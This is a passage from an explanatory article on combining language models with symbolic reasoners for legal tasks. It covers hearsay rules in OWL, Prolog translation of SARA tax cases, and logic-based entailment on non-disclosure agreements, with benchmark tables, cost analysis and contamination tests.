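| It asserts something | Martin in effect asserted that he punched James |
| Introduced for the issue | The evidence serves to resolve the disputed matter |
| Offered for its truth | It serves to establish the punch, rather than Martin's state of mind, for example |

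The reasoner combines these five facts with the rule and outputs "hearsay". The facts, the rule and the conclusion make up the proof trace.

A lawyer can inspect three of the four explanation tiers here: the evidence in the extracted passages, the facts in the five entries, and the rule itself. The wording tier has only the model's separate justifications, which are self-explanations and need the usual caution. They can still show where the model misread a condition. The full fourth justification adds that the condition holds when the value of the evidence depends on the claim being true. That is the fifth condition, so the model seems to have confused the two.

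### Correcting one fact

Suppose the model mistakenly records that the lawyer is offering Arthur's remark to prove that Mary robbed the bank. All five conditions then hold, and the system outputs "hearsay". If a lawyer deletes that entry and reruns the reasoner, the output changes to "not hearsay". The correction works because the reasoner receives only the listed facts, whereas the concept scores in the previous section could carry hidden information that still affects the output after a correction.

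Conduct such as a nod counts as a statement only if the person intended it as an assertion. If Martin was greeting the officer and had not heard the question, his nod was not a statement, and a lawyer might delete the entry that classifies it as one. But the verdict would stay the same, because the nod would still be recorded as an OutOfCourtStatement, and the reasoner would use the ontology to infer that it is a Statement. The lawyer has to delete the OutOfCourtStatement entry as well.

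By contrast, a correction that adds a missing fact changes "not hearsay" to "hearsay" only if the other four conditions already hold.

### What the encoded rule leaves out

The verdict on Martin's nod could be legally wrong even if the trace has no errors, because the encoded rule omits an exclusion. Rule 801(d)(2), as it appears in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, excludes a party's own statement from the definition of hearsay when the other side offers it against that party. If Martin is on trial for the punch and the prosecution offers his nod as evidence against him, the nod is not hearsay. Sadowski and Chudziak acknowledge that computer scientists wrote the definitions, and say that practical use would need extensive work by legal experts.

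This error is in the rules tier, where a lawyer can see it. SWRL cannot treat a missing fact as false, so adding the word "unless" to the rule would not be enough to fix the error. The programmer would have to define a further condition, such as "not an opposing party's statement", and the model would have to assert it in every case where the exclusion does not apply. Each exclusion added this way creates another condition that the model could get wrong.

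Written rules also change. In April, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ordered an amendment, effective December 1, 2026, to another exclusion in Rule 801, which covers a witness's earlier statement that contradicts their testimony. Under the old text, such a statement was excluded from the definition of hearsay only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury, at a proceeding or in a deposition. The new text drops that requirement. Updating an ontology that covered this exclusion would mean deleting one condition. A language model without the ontology may keep applying the old version, because most of the legal writing it learned from reflects that version.

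### Three tasks and eleven models

The 2026 experiment used 94 test items for each task. The hearsay items come from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. Hazy Research, a group at Stanford, says it wrote them by hand in five types, modelled on exercises in legal casebooks, so they are much shorter and tidier than a real case file.

In the science task, the system must decide whether an abstract describes a particular method being used for a particular purpose. A sentence about using a parsing technique to shorten sentences counts, but one that only compares two kinds of grammar does not.

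In the medical task, the system receives a trial's entry criteria and a statement about who may take part, and decides whether the statement follows from the criteria. The task involves no patients or medical records, so it is narrower than "trial eligibility" suggests. For example, one trial excludes people with "known claustrophobia". The statement that patients with an irrational fear of confined spaces are not eligible follows from this, if the reader knows that the two descriptions mean the same thing.

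Eleven models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did each task in several ways. One baseline, few-shot prompting, gave the model four or five solved examples and asked for an answer. Another asked it to reason step by step. A third condition kept the extraction steps of structured decomposition but replaced the reasoner with one further model call that gave the final verdict. The table gives average F1 scores. Its first column shows what a system would score by answering "yes" to everything, calculated from the number of yes cases in each task.

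| Task | Always "yes" | Few-shot | Step by step | Extraction, model decides | Extraction, reasoner decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | 60.7% | 73.2% | 76.4% | 75.2% | 75.9% |
| Methods in abstracts | 71.2% | 81.7% | 80.0% | 80.4% | 88.9% |
| Trial eligibility | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.0% | 54.5% | 74.4% |
| Average | 66.2% | 75.2% | 74.1% | 70.1% | 79.8% |

The average is 4.6 percentage points higher with the reasoner than with few-shot prompting. Sadowski and Chudziak compared the two across all 33 combinations of model and task with a paired t-test, which estimates how likely an average difference this large would be if the method had no effect. The result was t(32) = 2.88, p = 0.007. This probably overstates the certainty, because the test treats the 33 results as independent even though all eleven models answered the same 94 questions on each task. Only the science task shows a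 significant gain on its own (p = 0.034). The p-value is 0.104 for trial eligibility and 0.402 for hearsay, where asking for step-by-step reasoning did slightly better than the full method.

Accuracy rose much less than F1, from 78.4% to 80.0%. The method mainly made systems answer "yes" more often. They found 84.7% of the true yes cases instead of 69.0%, but the share of their yes answers that were right fell from 85.3% to 79.4%. F1 rose more than accuracy because it does not count correct "no" answers.

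### Separating the prompting from the reasoner

The last two columns of the table separate the effect of extraction from that of the reasoner. On its own, extraction by structured prompting lowered the average by about 5 points, from 75.2% to 70.1%. Using the reasoner to reach the verdict then raised it by nearly 10 points, to 79.8%.

Those averages depend heavily on a few models. On hearsay, seven of the eleven models did better when they gave the verdict themselves. The reasoner has a slightly higher average only because DeepSeek v3.2 scored 48.1% without it and 77.6% with it. On the science task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3.2 account for more than three-quarters of the reasoner's advantage. Most of the other models had little trouble combining the properties themselves.

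Trial eligibility is the only task where the reasoner helped every model, by about 20 points on average. But the rule in this task involves almost no reasoning. Its decisive condition is that the statement follows from the criteria, which is the very question the model has to answer in this task. The model answers it during extraction, and the reasoner passes the answer on. The large gap therefore measures how much worse the models scored when asked again. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 8.2% when it gave the verdict itself, which is what a system would get by accepting two of the 47 true statements and rejecting everything else.

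The trace in this task gives a clinician almost no information. It records only that the claim about claustrophobia follows from the criteria because the model judged that it does. The whole decision is made in the facts tier, and the only reason given is the model's own justification. A useful trace would need the criteria themselves as rules. If a trial admits only patients whose lymph node status is N0 or N1, a reasoner can derive that someone with N2 is excluded and cite the criterion responsible. The model would then have to extract the patient's status, which a clinician can check against the record. However, someone would have to encode the criteria of every trial.

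Even a complete set of rules helps only when the rules determine the answer. Sadowski and Chudziak tried the method on diagnosing respiratory infections, where the same symptoms can fit several illnesses, and it scored an F1 of 14.5%, compared with 97.9% for few-shot prompting.

### Too many yeses

The experiments mostly show models answering yes too often, apparently because a model given a list of properties to look for tends to find them. A rule with five conditions should produce the opposite error, since missing any one of them blocks the conclusion. In the 2025 tests, the scores for Llama 3.3 70B imply that it labelled 85 of 94 items as hearsay, when only 41 were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 79.8% with few-shot prompting to 66.0% with the basic version of the method.

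The remedy in the 2025 paper was to ask the model about opposites, both "in court" and "out of court", so that it could not agree to one without considering the other. With these paired questions, OpenAI's o1 reached 93.6% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for the same method without them and 78.7% for few-shot prompting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell further, to 62.8%. In the 2026 experiment, the paired questions lowered average F1 from 79.8% to 74.8%. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that newer models have less of this bias and that the extra questions add chances for error. They now advise using as few properties as possible.

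The basic method lowered F1 in 10 of the 33 combinations of model and task. The largest drop was for Claude 4.5 Haiku on hearsay, from 74.4% to 58.3%. In the Claude and Gemini families, the larger model gained more than the smaller one, which fits the idea that extraction needs a capable model. GPT-5 Nano is an exception, since it is the smallest GPT-5 model tested but had the largest average gain of all, at 11.5 points.

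Whether the extra "yes" answers matter depends on how they are used. In a search for documents that might contain hearsay, a lawyer reviews whatever the system flags, and a false alarm takes a few minutes to dismiss. If a court relied on the system's answer, each false finding of hearsay could exclude evidence that a party was entitled to use.

### Objections from the reviewers

Sadowski and Chudziak submitted the 2026 paper to the *Semantic Web* journal, which publishes its reviews. In April and May 2026, three anonymous reviewers all asked for major revision. One objected that the paper promotes OWL for its expressive power but tests only rules that join a few conditions with "and". The criticism is fair because a short program that checked five conditions would have given the same verdicts. The reviewer also asked how much work it takes to build an ontology, which the submitted version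 did not estimate.

Another reviewer asked whether the ontologies had been written with knowledge of the test data. The phrase "told his brother", which the prompt gives as a cue for an out-of-court statement, also appears among the paper's examples of what the system extracted from the hearsay test items. The phrase is common, so this may be a coincidence, but testing on new items written by someone else would answer the question. The reviewer also wanted larger test sets and comparisons with stronger systems, such as models trained for each task.

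The open-world assumption seems unlikely to cause the extra yeses, though the same review suggested it might by letting rules apply when the evidence is ambiguous. A missing fact blocks the conclusion, so the assumption should produce more noes. The 2025 version, which used a solver and no OWL, also had the bias.

According to the Semantic Web journal's *FAQ*, authors' replies in cover letters stay private, so the public response is the revised paper, which was under review in August 2026. In response to the point about OWL, its abstract describes a new demonstration that uses class hierarchies, property chains and consistency checks. It also describes the ontologies as "derived from authoritative rule sources", whereas the earlier abstract called them "expert-authored". Under its rules, the journal will reject the revised paper unless the next decision is acceptance or minor revision.

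The most important request was for an analysis of failures. The method's main claimed advantage is that people can trace a wrong verdict to a wrong fact, but the version under review does not do this for any error. Neither paper reports how often the individual properties are right. A verdict can be right even when some of the facts behind it are wrong, as in the citizenship example, so scoring the verdicts can miss these mistakes, although Sadowski and Chudziak argue that it captures them. Checking the properties for all 94 hearsay items would take 470 yes-or-no judgments, five per item, which a few law students could probably make in a day or two.

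## Income tax: translating cases into logic programs

A short program could have applied the hearsay rule, which joined five conditions with "and". A symbolic layer has more to do in tax law, because the rules refer to one another, have exceptions and need arithmetic. The most widely used dataset for this kind of reasoning is SARA (StAtutory Reasoning Assessment), which Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) introduced in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*. It contains nine sections of the US Internal Revenue Code, on tax rates, marital status, dependants, exemptions, deductions and the unemployment tax that employers pay. The researchers cut these to about 16 pages and edited out ambiguities. They also wrote 376 short cases about people such as Alice and Bob. In 276 of them, the question is whether a statement about how the law applies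 to the case is true, for example that a certain subsection applies to Alice in 2018. In the other 100, the question is how much tax someone owes.

The researchers also translated every section and case into Prolog by hand, and the resulting program answers all the questions correctly. The rules and facts are therefore enough to settle every case. Real tax work is harder because it involves vague terms and earlier court decisions, which SARA leaves out.

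### One case as text, facts and a query

In the ninth tax case, Alice and Bob married on April 5, 2012 and have a son, Charlie, born in September 2017. They file jointly and take the standard deduction. In 2018, Alice's income was $36,991 and Bob's was $41,990. Bob lived separately and paid 60% of the cost of the home where Alice and Charlie lived. Those details could matter if the couple filed separate returns, but they do not affect the tax on their joint return.

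In SARA's notation, the marriage and Alice's income look like this:

```
marriage_(wedding_2012).
start_(wedding_2012, "2012-04-05").
agent_(wedding_2012, alice).
agent_(wedding_2012, bob).

income_(alice_income_2018).
agent_(alice_income_2018, alice).
amount_(alice_income_2018, 36991).
start_(alice_income_2018, "2018-12-31").
```

The first line of each group names an event, and the other lines attach people, dates and amounts to it. The question about the couple's tax becomes the query `tax(alice, 2018, Amount)`, which asks Prolog to find a value for Amount that it can prove. Prolog works backwards from the query. The tax depends on the filing status and the taxable income, the taxable income depends on the couple's earnings and deductions, and the search continues until it reaches facts in the list. For a couple filing jointly in 2018, SARA's rules give a standard deduction of $24,000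 and no personal exemptions, so the calculation is

$$36{,}991 + 41{,}990 - 24{,}000 = 54{,}981$$

$$5{,}535 + 0.28 \times (54{,}981 - 36{,}900) = 10{,}597.68$$

SARA rounds this to $10,598. The real couple would have owed less. SARA leaves out the lower rates that applied from 2018, and with those rates the tax is $6,216.72, according to Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) in *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?*

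### Direct answers and translations

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) compares three ways of answering the 100 tax calculations. In direct answering, the model reads the statutes and the case and calculates the tax itself. In full translation, it turns the relevant statutes and the case into a Prolog program, which a separate engine runs. If the program crashes or takes more than ten seconds, the system abstains so that a person can decide.

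The third method uses SARA's hand-coded statutes, so the model translates only the case. The model's prompt also includes five similar cases with their hand-made translations, which another model selects from the remaining 99. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the true amount to the nearest dollar.

| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
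| o3 | Direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| o3 | Full translation | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| o3 | Hand-coded statutes | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60.26 |
| GPT-5 | Direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5 | Full translation | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5 | Hand-coded statutes | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct | 48 | 52 | 0 | $532.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | Full translation | 39 | 31 | 30 | $228.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | Hand-coded statutes | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |

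Full translation helped o3 a great deal. For GPT-5, it removed 11 wrong answers but also 23 correct ones. The answers that GPT-5's programs produced were right 80% of the time, compared with 76% for direct answering, so the abstentions did little to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

The jump from 39 to 87 for GPT-4.1 is more informative. Better arithmetic cannot explain it, because the same Prolog engine does the arithmetic in both conditions. The model no longer has to interpret the statutes, and it has examples to copy. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, but earlier results suggest that interpretation matters. Blair-Stanek and colleagues found that in all 22 answers where GPT-4 was off by at least 10%, the errors came from misreading the statutes.

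Models that write long chains of thought were no better at translating cases for the hand-coded statutes. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, got 78 cases right, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, got 40 right and abstained on 44. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that training for step-by-step reasoning may make a model worse at the simpler task of copying a notation.

### What a wrong answer costs

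The last column of the table comes from a formula that estimates what each answer would cost if someone used it on a real tax return. With y as the tax owed and ŷ as the system's answer, the cost of one case is

$$\text{cost} = \begin{cases} \hat{y} - y & \text{if the answer is too high} \\ 0.2\,(y - \hat{y}) & \text{if } y - \hat{y} > \max(\$5{,}000,\ 0.1y) \\ \$270 & \text{if the system abstains} \\ \$0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

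An overpayment costs its full amount. The 20% is the US penalty for a "substantial understatement", and $270 is what the average American spends on filing a return. For Alice and Bob, who owe $10,598 under SARA's rules, 10% of the tax is less than $5,000, so the penalty applies only if the answer is more than $5,000 too low. Three possible outcomes are:

| Answer | How it could arise | Error | Cost |
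|---|---|---|---|
| $17,318 | The standard deduction is missing | $6,720 too high | $6,720 |
| $1,949 | Bob's income is missing | $8,649 too low | $1,730 |
| None | The system abstains | None | $270 |

More than half of o3's direct answers were right, but they cost over $6,000 per case under this formula, so some of the wrong ones must have been very large overestimates. The formula also favours GPT-5's translations over its direct answers, although fewer of the translations gave correct results. But the $299 figure has a 90% margin of error of about $288, so a few large errors could account for the difference.

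GPT-5 with hand-coded statutes has the lowest cost, at $15.78 per case. The paper's discussion attributes this figure to a system that answers only when two translations agree, but its results list $15.78 for a single translation and $29.28 for two. Five abstentions account for $13.50 of the $15.78. The nine wrong answers add the other $2.28, partly because the formula assigns no cost to many underpayments. Telling Alice and Bob that they owed $6,217 would be $4,381 too low by SARA's rules and would cost nothing. A system that reported $4,000 too little every time would also cost nothing, though it would never be right. The formula leaves out interest, stress and the time spent dealing with the tax office, so it is better read alongside the counts than in place of them.

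A system that makes no errors can still be expensive if it abstains often. When GPT-4.1 had to reach the same result by direct answering and by translation with hand-coded statutes, it got 47 cases right and none wrong, and abstained on 53. The abstentions alone cost $143.10 per case. Accepting an answer when two translations agreed gave 81 right, 5 wrong and 14 abstentions, at a cost of $40.08 per case. A taxpayer who fears an audit might still prefer the system with no errors.

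However, crashes only expose malformed programs, so a program with the wrong income in it can run without being flagged. Comparing two attempts catches some of these errors, but not those the model makes both times. The same problem arises when translating contracts.

### Have the models seen the cases before?

SARA has been on the web since 2020, and each tax case's file contains both the text and the correct answer. A model may have seen both in training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI certainly knew the dataset, because its presenter pasted in the ninth case word for word at the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 answered $10,597.68. Blair-Stanek and colleagues think OpenAI took this for the correct answer because it matched the one in SARA's file. GPT-4 was probably not recalling that answer from training, though, because it changed its answer to $6,216.72, which is right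 under the real law, when the researchers added the missing 2018 rates to the statutes.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested for contamination more systematically with a multiple-choice quiz. Each question shows four versions of a case and asks which one comes from SARA word for word, with "none" as a fifth option. In the first round, all four versions are paraphrases, so a model that picks one is guessing, and its guesses reveal which positions it favours. In the second round, the researchers put the original in a position that the model rarely picks. The score is

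$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is how often the model picks the original and p_e is how often it picked that position when the original wasn't there. If a model chose option B 10% of the time in the first round and 91% of the time once B was the original, its score would be (0.91 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 90%.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.5% to 92%, depending on the position. GPT-5.2 scored 67% to 73%, GPT-4.1 31% to 37% and GPT-4o 24.5% to 29%. These scores measure recognition of the wording, and a model can recognise a text without having memorised its answer. A strong model might also detect slightly unnatural wording in the paraphrases, although the researchers told the model that wrote them to avoid this.

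### Changing the rules and the cases

A better test is to change the problem so that a remembered answer no longer helps. Kordjamshidi and colleagues altered amounts and dates in the statutes, changed the amounts in the cases by up to 30%, and combined both changes. They made the same edits to the text and to the Prolog code, then ran the code to get the new correct answers. Models either answered directly or translated the case into Prolog for use with SARA's Prolog statutes. The table covers the 100 true-or-false questions that involve numbers.

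| Model | Direct, original | Direct, both changed | Prolog, original | Prolog, both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 73% | 95% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 75% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 82% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 84% | 94% | 84% |
| Average of 12 models | 93% | 78% | 94% | 92% |

The large contrast for GPT-5 is consistent with the idea that contamination inflated the original scores. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which recognised the fewest cases in the quiz, did not get worse at answering directly. Among the other models, the number of cases recognised was only loosely related to the drop in score. Claude Opus 4 recognised more cases than GPT-5.1, but its score fell by 10 points while GPT-5.1's fell by 24.

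Some of the Prolog method's stability comes from its design. The model translates only the facts, and the engine applies the thresholds in the code, so changing the rules doesn't change the model's input. This is an advantage when Congress changes a tax rate, but it doesn't show that the model reasons better.

How the researchers built the test may also exaggerate the fall in direct-answering scores. The correct answers come from the same code that the Prolog method uses. If an edit changed the code but not the text, a model that read the text correctly would be marked wrong, while the Prolog method would be marked right. The researchers checked the new rules by hand, but only some of the new cases. When they changed only the rules, all 12 models scored between 80% and 85% by direct answering, although their original scores ranged from 80% to 99%. This narrow range might mean that the models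 find the same questions hard or that some questions are faulty. When the researchers changed the cases, they also created false statements for the test by shifting the correct amount by only 1% to 5%, so rough arithmetic may no longer be good enough.

On tax calculations, changing both had a smaller effect. The average score fell from 58% to 50% for direct answers and from 83% to 80% through Prolog. Some individual scores through Prolog fell further: o4-mini's dropped from 85% to 70% on these calculations, and GPT-4o's from 92% to 80% on the true-or-false questions with numbers. The original translations are as public as the original answers, so contamination could also have helped models translate the original cases. But GPT-4o recognised few of the cases, so its drop probably has another cause.

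### Where direct answers do better

All 12 models did better on the full set of original true-or-false questions when they answered directly than when they translated the case into Prolog. Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.85% directly and 86.80% with Prolog, and GPT-5 scored 92.65% and 86.40%. Almost the whole gap comes from the 172 questions that need no arithmetic, such as whether Bob counts as Alice's dependant. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% directly and 80% with Prolog on these, and 99% and 98% on the questions that need arithmetic.

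When a case needs no calculation, the engine adds little, but the model can still mistranslate the case. SARA's notation is strict about details that a human reader would not notice. In a "son" relationship, the "agent" is the child and the "patient" is the parent, but in a "father" relationship the roles are reversed. A model that swaps them would record a mother as her son's child. Some cases also state a legal conclusion, such as that a person satisfies section 152(c)(1), and the model must write it in exactly the form that the rules expect. In *Connecting Symbolic Statutory Reasoning with Legal Information Extraction*, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) found that the accuracy of symbolic reasoning on SARA directly tracked the quality of the extracted facts.

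Memorised answers may also help models that answer these questions directly. Kordjamshidi and colleagues paraphrased the questions and the scores barely changed, which shows that models cope well with new wording. However, the paraphrases kept the original answers, so a model could still use one it had memorised.

For tax calculations, by contrast, models do better using Prolog than answering directly. GPT-4o's score rose from 10% to 82%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 81% to 87.5%. Models that are better at calculating tax on their own usually gain less.

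### What an auditor can check

A proof trace lets an auditor check a figure without relying on the model's explanation of it. In SARA, each subsection is a separate rule labelled with its number, so an auditor can follow Alice and Bob's tax back to section 1 for the rate and section 63 for the deduction.

The two wrong answers in the cost example show how this helps. If the system reports $1,949, the trace has no income for Bob, which is an error in the facts tier. The auditor can add the income and run the program again. If the system reports $17,318, the facts may be complete, and the missing deduction is an error in the rules tier. That error is more likely when the model also translates the statutes, because the hand-coded statutes apply the standard deduction automatically.

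Another reason full translation makes an audit much more laborious is that the model writes a new version of the law for each taxpayer. Two neighbours with identical finances could get different versions of section 63. Each trace would be faithful to its own program, and the auditor would have to compare both programs with the statute. With hand-coded statutes, experts check the rules once and an auditor can concentrate on the facts.

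Either way, the evidence tier is missing, because the facts do not record which sentence they came from. This is a minor problem in a case of five sentences but a serious one with a year of bank statements. Missing facts are also more dangerous here than in the hearsay system, where they could only block a conclusion. Prolog treats anything it cannot prove as false, so if the model leaves out Alice's marriage, a rule for unmarried people can apply to her, and the program returns a wrong amount with a complete trace. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) attribute 42% to 52% of persistent errors on SARA's hard calculations to wrong facts, such as filing status.

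### Who writes the rules?

The best results on SARA depend on statutes that people had already translated. In *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges*, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2021) pointed out that the Prolog solver needed experts to translate the statutes and every new case. Language models now do most of the translation for cases, but statutes are still expensive to translate. Direct File, the US government's tax-filing service, took more than two years and at least $16 million to build, according to Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) in *Law And Order*.

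The costs in Jurayj and colleagues' experiment suggest roughly when such spending would pay off. The cheapest system with hand-coded statutes cost $15.78 per case and the cheapest without them cost $47.43, a saving of $31.65. At that rate, recovering $16 million would take about half a million returns. That sum paid for a whole filing service, not just coding rules, so the real threshold could be much lower. However, somebody also has to update the code every year as tax law changes.

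Replacing the solver with another language model does not look promising. *Imprompt* (July 2026) describes a language for prompt programs, whose steps a model carries out itself. Its best mode reached 51.4% accuracy in a test of three models on SARA's 276 true-or-false questions.

Han and colleagues had models write the rules in advance, working from official tax forms and their instructions. Their system treats each box on a form as a small function and asks a model to write the code for it. It then runs the code on sample returns and asks the model to rewrite any function whose output differs from the expected value. The final test uses returns from *TaxCalcBench* (2025), on which the best model of that year got about a third right. For the 2025 tax year, GPT-6 got 38% of returns right when it answered directly and 66% with web search. Programs it wrote in a single pass got 95% right, and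 after repair they got 100%. The percentages suggest that the researchers scored 50 returns for direct answers and 40 for programs, so the comparison may not be exact, but this wouldn't explain such a large gap.

This task differs from SARA. Forms spell out the calculation for ordinary taxpayers, while statutes leave much of it implicit. The income is also given as labelled inputs, so it does not have to be extracted from a written description of a case. A complete tax assistant would need this method for the rules and something like Jurayj and colleagues' method for the facts, and either could introduce errors.

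A perfect test score also leaves parts of the code unchecked. The returns used for repair covered only 44% of the program's branches, which are the alternative paths it takes for different taxpayers, and the test returns covered 73%. To look for remaining errors, Han and colleagues took 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 and tried to prove that each always gave the same result as a reference version. They succeeded for 43. Opus had made a mistake in six of the other seven. In the last, the reference version wrongly gave qualifying widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 stated in the instructions.

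## Non-disclosure agreements: when accuracy and faithfulness part ways

SARA's rules and facts settle every case, partly because the researchers edited out the ambiguities. Real company contracts leave more unstated. A company that receives confidential information under a non-disclosure agreement promises to keep it secret and use it only for certain purposes. Koreeda and Manning (2021), in *ContractNLI*, collected 607 of these agreements from the web and US securities filings. They compared each one with the same 17 statements, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination", and recorded whether the contract entails the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it.

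*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods on part of this dataset. In the first, a language model reads a clause and a statement and labels them directly. In the second, it translates both into logic and works out the label from its own translation. In the third, it does the translation but the Z3 solver works out the label. All five models tested were more accurate when they reasoned over the logic themselves than when the solver did, but their answers often differed from what the logic implied.

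### Testing whether a statement follows

Call the clause P, for premise, and the statement H, for hypothesis. As in any solver test, H follows if P and the negation of H cannot both be true. A second check, on P and H themselves, detects contradictions:

$$\begin{aligned}
P \land \lnot H \text{ cannot be true} &\;\Rightarrow\; \text{entailment} \\
P \land H \text{ cannot be true} &\;\Rightarrow\; \text{contradiction} \\
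\text{neither of these} &\;\Rightarrow\; \text{neutral}
\end{aligned}$$

One clause in the data rules out reading the agreement "as granting the Recipient any right whatsoever" over the confidential information. The statement to test is that the agreement gives the receiving party no right to that information. With r standing for such a right, a simple translation of the clause and of the statement's negation is

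$$P:\ \lnot \exists r\ \text{Grants}(\text{recipient}, r) \qquad\qquad \lnot H:\ \exists r\ \text{Grants}(\text{recipient}, r)$$

The clause means that no such right exists, and the negated statement means that at least one does. The solver finds that these cannot both be true, so the original statement follows from the clause.

This works only because the translation uses one name, "recipient", for the party named as the Recipient in the clause and the Receiving Party in the statement. If a model used two names, the solver would treat them as possibly different companies. It could then find a situation in which the Recipient has no rights but the Receiving Party does, and the result would be neutral.

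### Why 71 labels moved from entailment to neutral

The original ContractNLI labels mostly reflect how a lawyer would read the contract. Wang and colleagues relabelled examples by hand under the strict definition, which counts only what the clause guarantees. They changed 71 labels from entailment to neutral, 18 from contradiction to neutral, and 20 in other ways. Working back from the final counts, 210 examples were originally labelled entailment, and about a third of them lost that label.

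The usual reason was an unstated assumption. One clause allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The corresponding statement is that the receiving party may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. A lawyer would probably accept this, but it follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and the parties might have settled that by email. Wang and Gilpin (2026), in *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, do not treat the original labels as errors because, in their view, a conclusion can be legally sound but formally invalid when it depends on a norm that the contract does not state.

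It is not always clear what counts as an assumption. Another clause covers information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". Wang and colleagues labelled as neutral the statement that confidential information may include verbally conveyed information, because the clause does not mention speech. But speaking is plainly a way of disclosing something, and recognising this requires only knowing what the words mean. The researchers allowed that kind of knowledge when they treated "Recipient" and "Receiving Party" as the same company. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) reports a less strict rule, which a system learned from the original labels. The rule accepts paraphrases as entailment and gives "oral or written form" as an equivalent of "verbally conveyed".

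The annotators also had trouble telling entailment from neutral, which caused most of their disagreements. Two of them agreed on 81% of labels, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.627, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A logician settled the disagreements.

For some of the relabelled examples, the researchers added a version whose statement no longer needs the assumption. In the last example, they changed "verbally conveyed information" to "recorded information", which the clause covers explicitly.

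The paper gives several sizes for the resulting dataset. It mentions 400 relabelled examples and a total of 610 after the additions, but the final label counts add up to 500 (153 entailed, 52 contradicted and 295 neutral). The results appear to use the set of 610, because the paper reports that always answering "neutral" would score 48%, which matches 295 out of 610 but not 295 out of 500. The extra 110 examples would then be the added versions, which are all entailed or contradicted. However, one of the reported error rates is 0.18%, or one example in about 550, so some runs may have left examples out.

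### Accuracy for five models

The table shows how often each method gave the strict label. Besides the three main methods, the researchers tested a second form of direct answering, in which the model received the long instructions for translating into logic but was asked only for a label. The last column shows the share of examples for which the model never produced a valid program for the solver.

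| Model | Direct | Direct, long instructions | Model reasons over logic | Solver | No valid program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

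Wang and colleagues conclude that adding formal structure improves performance, but most of the improvement was in Claude, which gained almost 20 percentage points by reasoning over logic. Qwen and Llama gained 4.0 and 2.7 points, while DeepSeek lost 4.2 and GPT-OSS lost 0.7, so the average gain across these four models was less than half a point.

The long instructions on their own lowered accuracy for all five models, by 3.6 to 15.9 points, probably because they require the model to write down the assumptions a contract normally carries, which the strict labels do not allow for. Every model labelled neutral statements as entailed more often with the long instructions than with the short ones.

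### Too much entailment or too little

Most errors confuse entailment with neutral. The first figure in each cell of the next table is the share of all examples in which a neutral statement received the entailment label, and the second is the share in which an entailed statement received the neutral label.

| Model | Direct | Model reasons over logic | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3%; 2.5% | 8.9%; 6.5% | 3.9%; 5.4% |
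| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1%; 9.8% | 2.9%; 26.2% | 1.1%; 21.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4%; 6.5% | 7.4%; 17.9% | 8.2%; 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9%; 1.3% | 15.4%; 9.6% | 12.6%; 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4%; 4.2% | 18.8%; 6.7% | 11.3%; 27.3% |

When the models answered directly, they mostly erred by finding entailment that the clause did not guarantee. With all five models' translations, the solver more often made the opposite error, missing entailment that the clause did guarantee. When the models reasoned over logic, Claude, Qwen and Llama still found too much entailment, while DeepSeek and GPT-OSS found too little.

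*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) helps explain the errors in direct answers. In its experiments, researchers hid terms of a contract and asked models what the parties had agreed. Given only the rest of the contract, the models were right 88% of the time. About two-thirds of this accuracy came from general expectations about how deals work, and one-third from the specific language of the contract. When the researchers withheld the contract entirely, the models still guessed most terms correctly. Such a model will often supply a missing assumption correctly, but its label then depends partly on what contracts usually contain, and a party in a dispute needs to know whether the assumption is in the contract at issue.

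### Answers that only look formal

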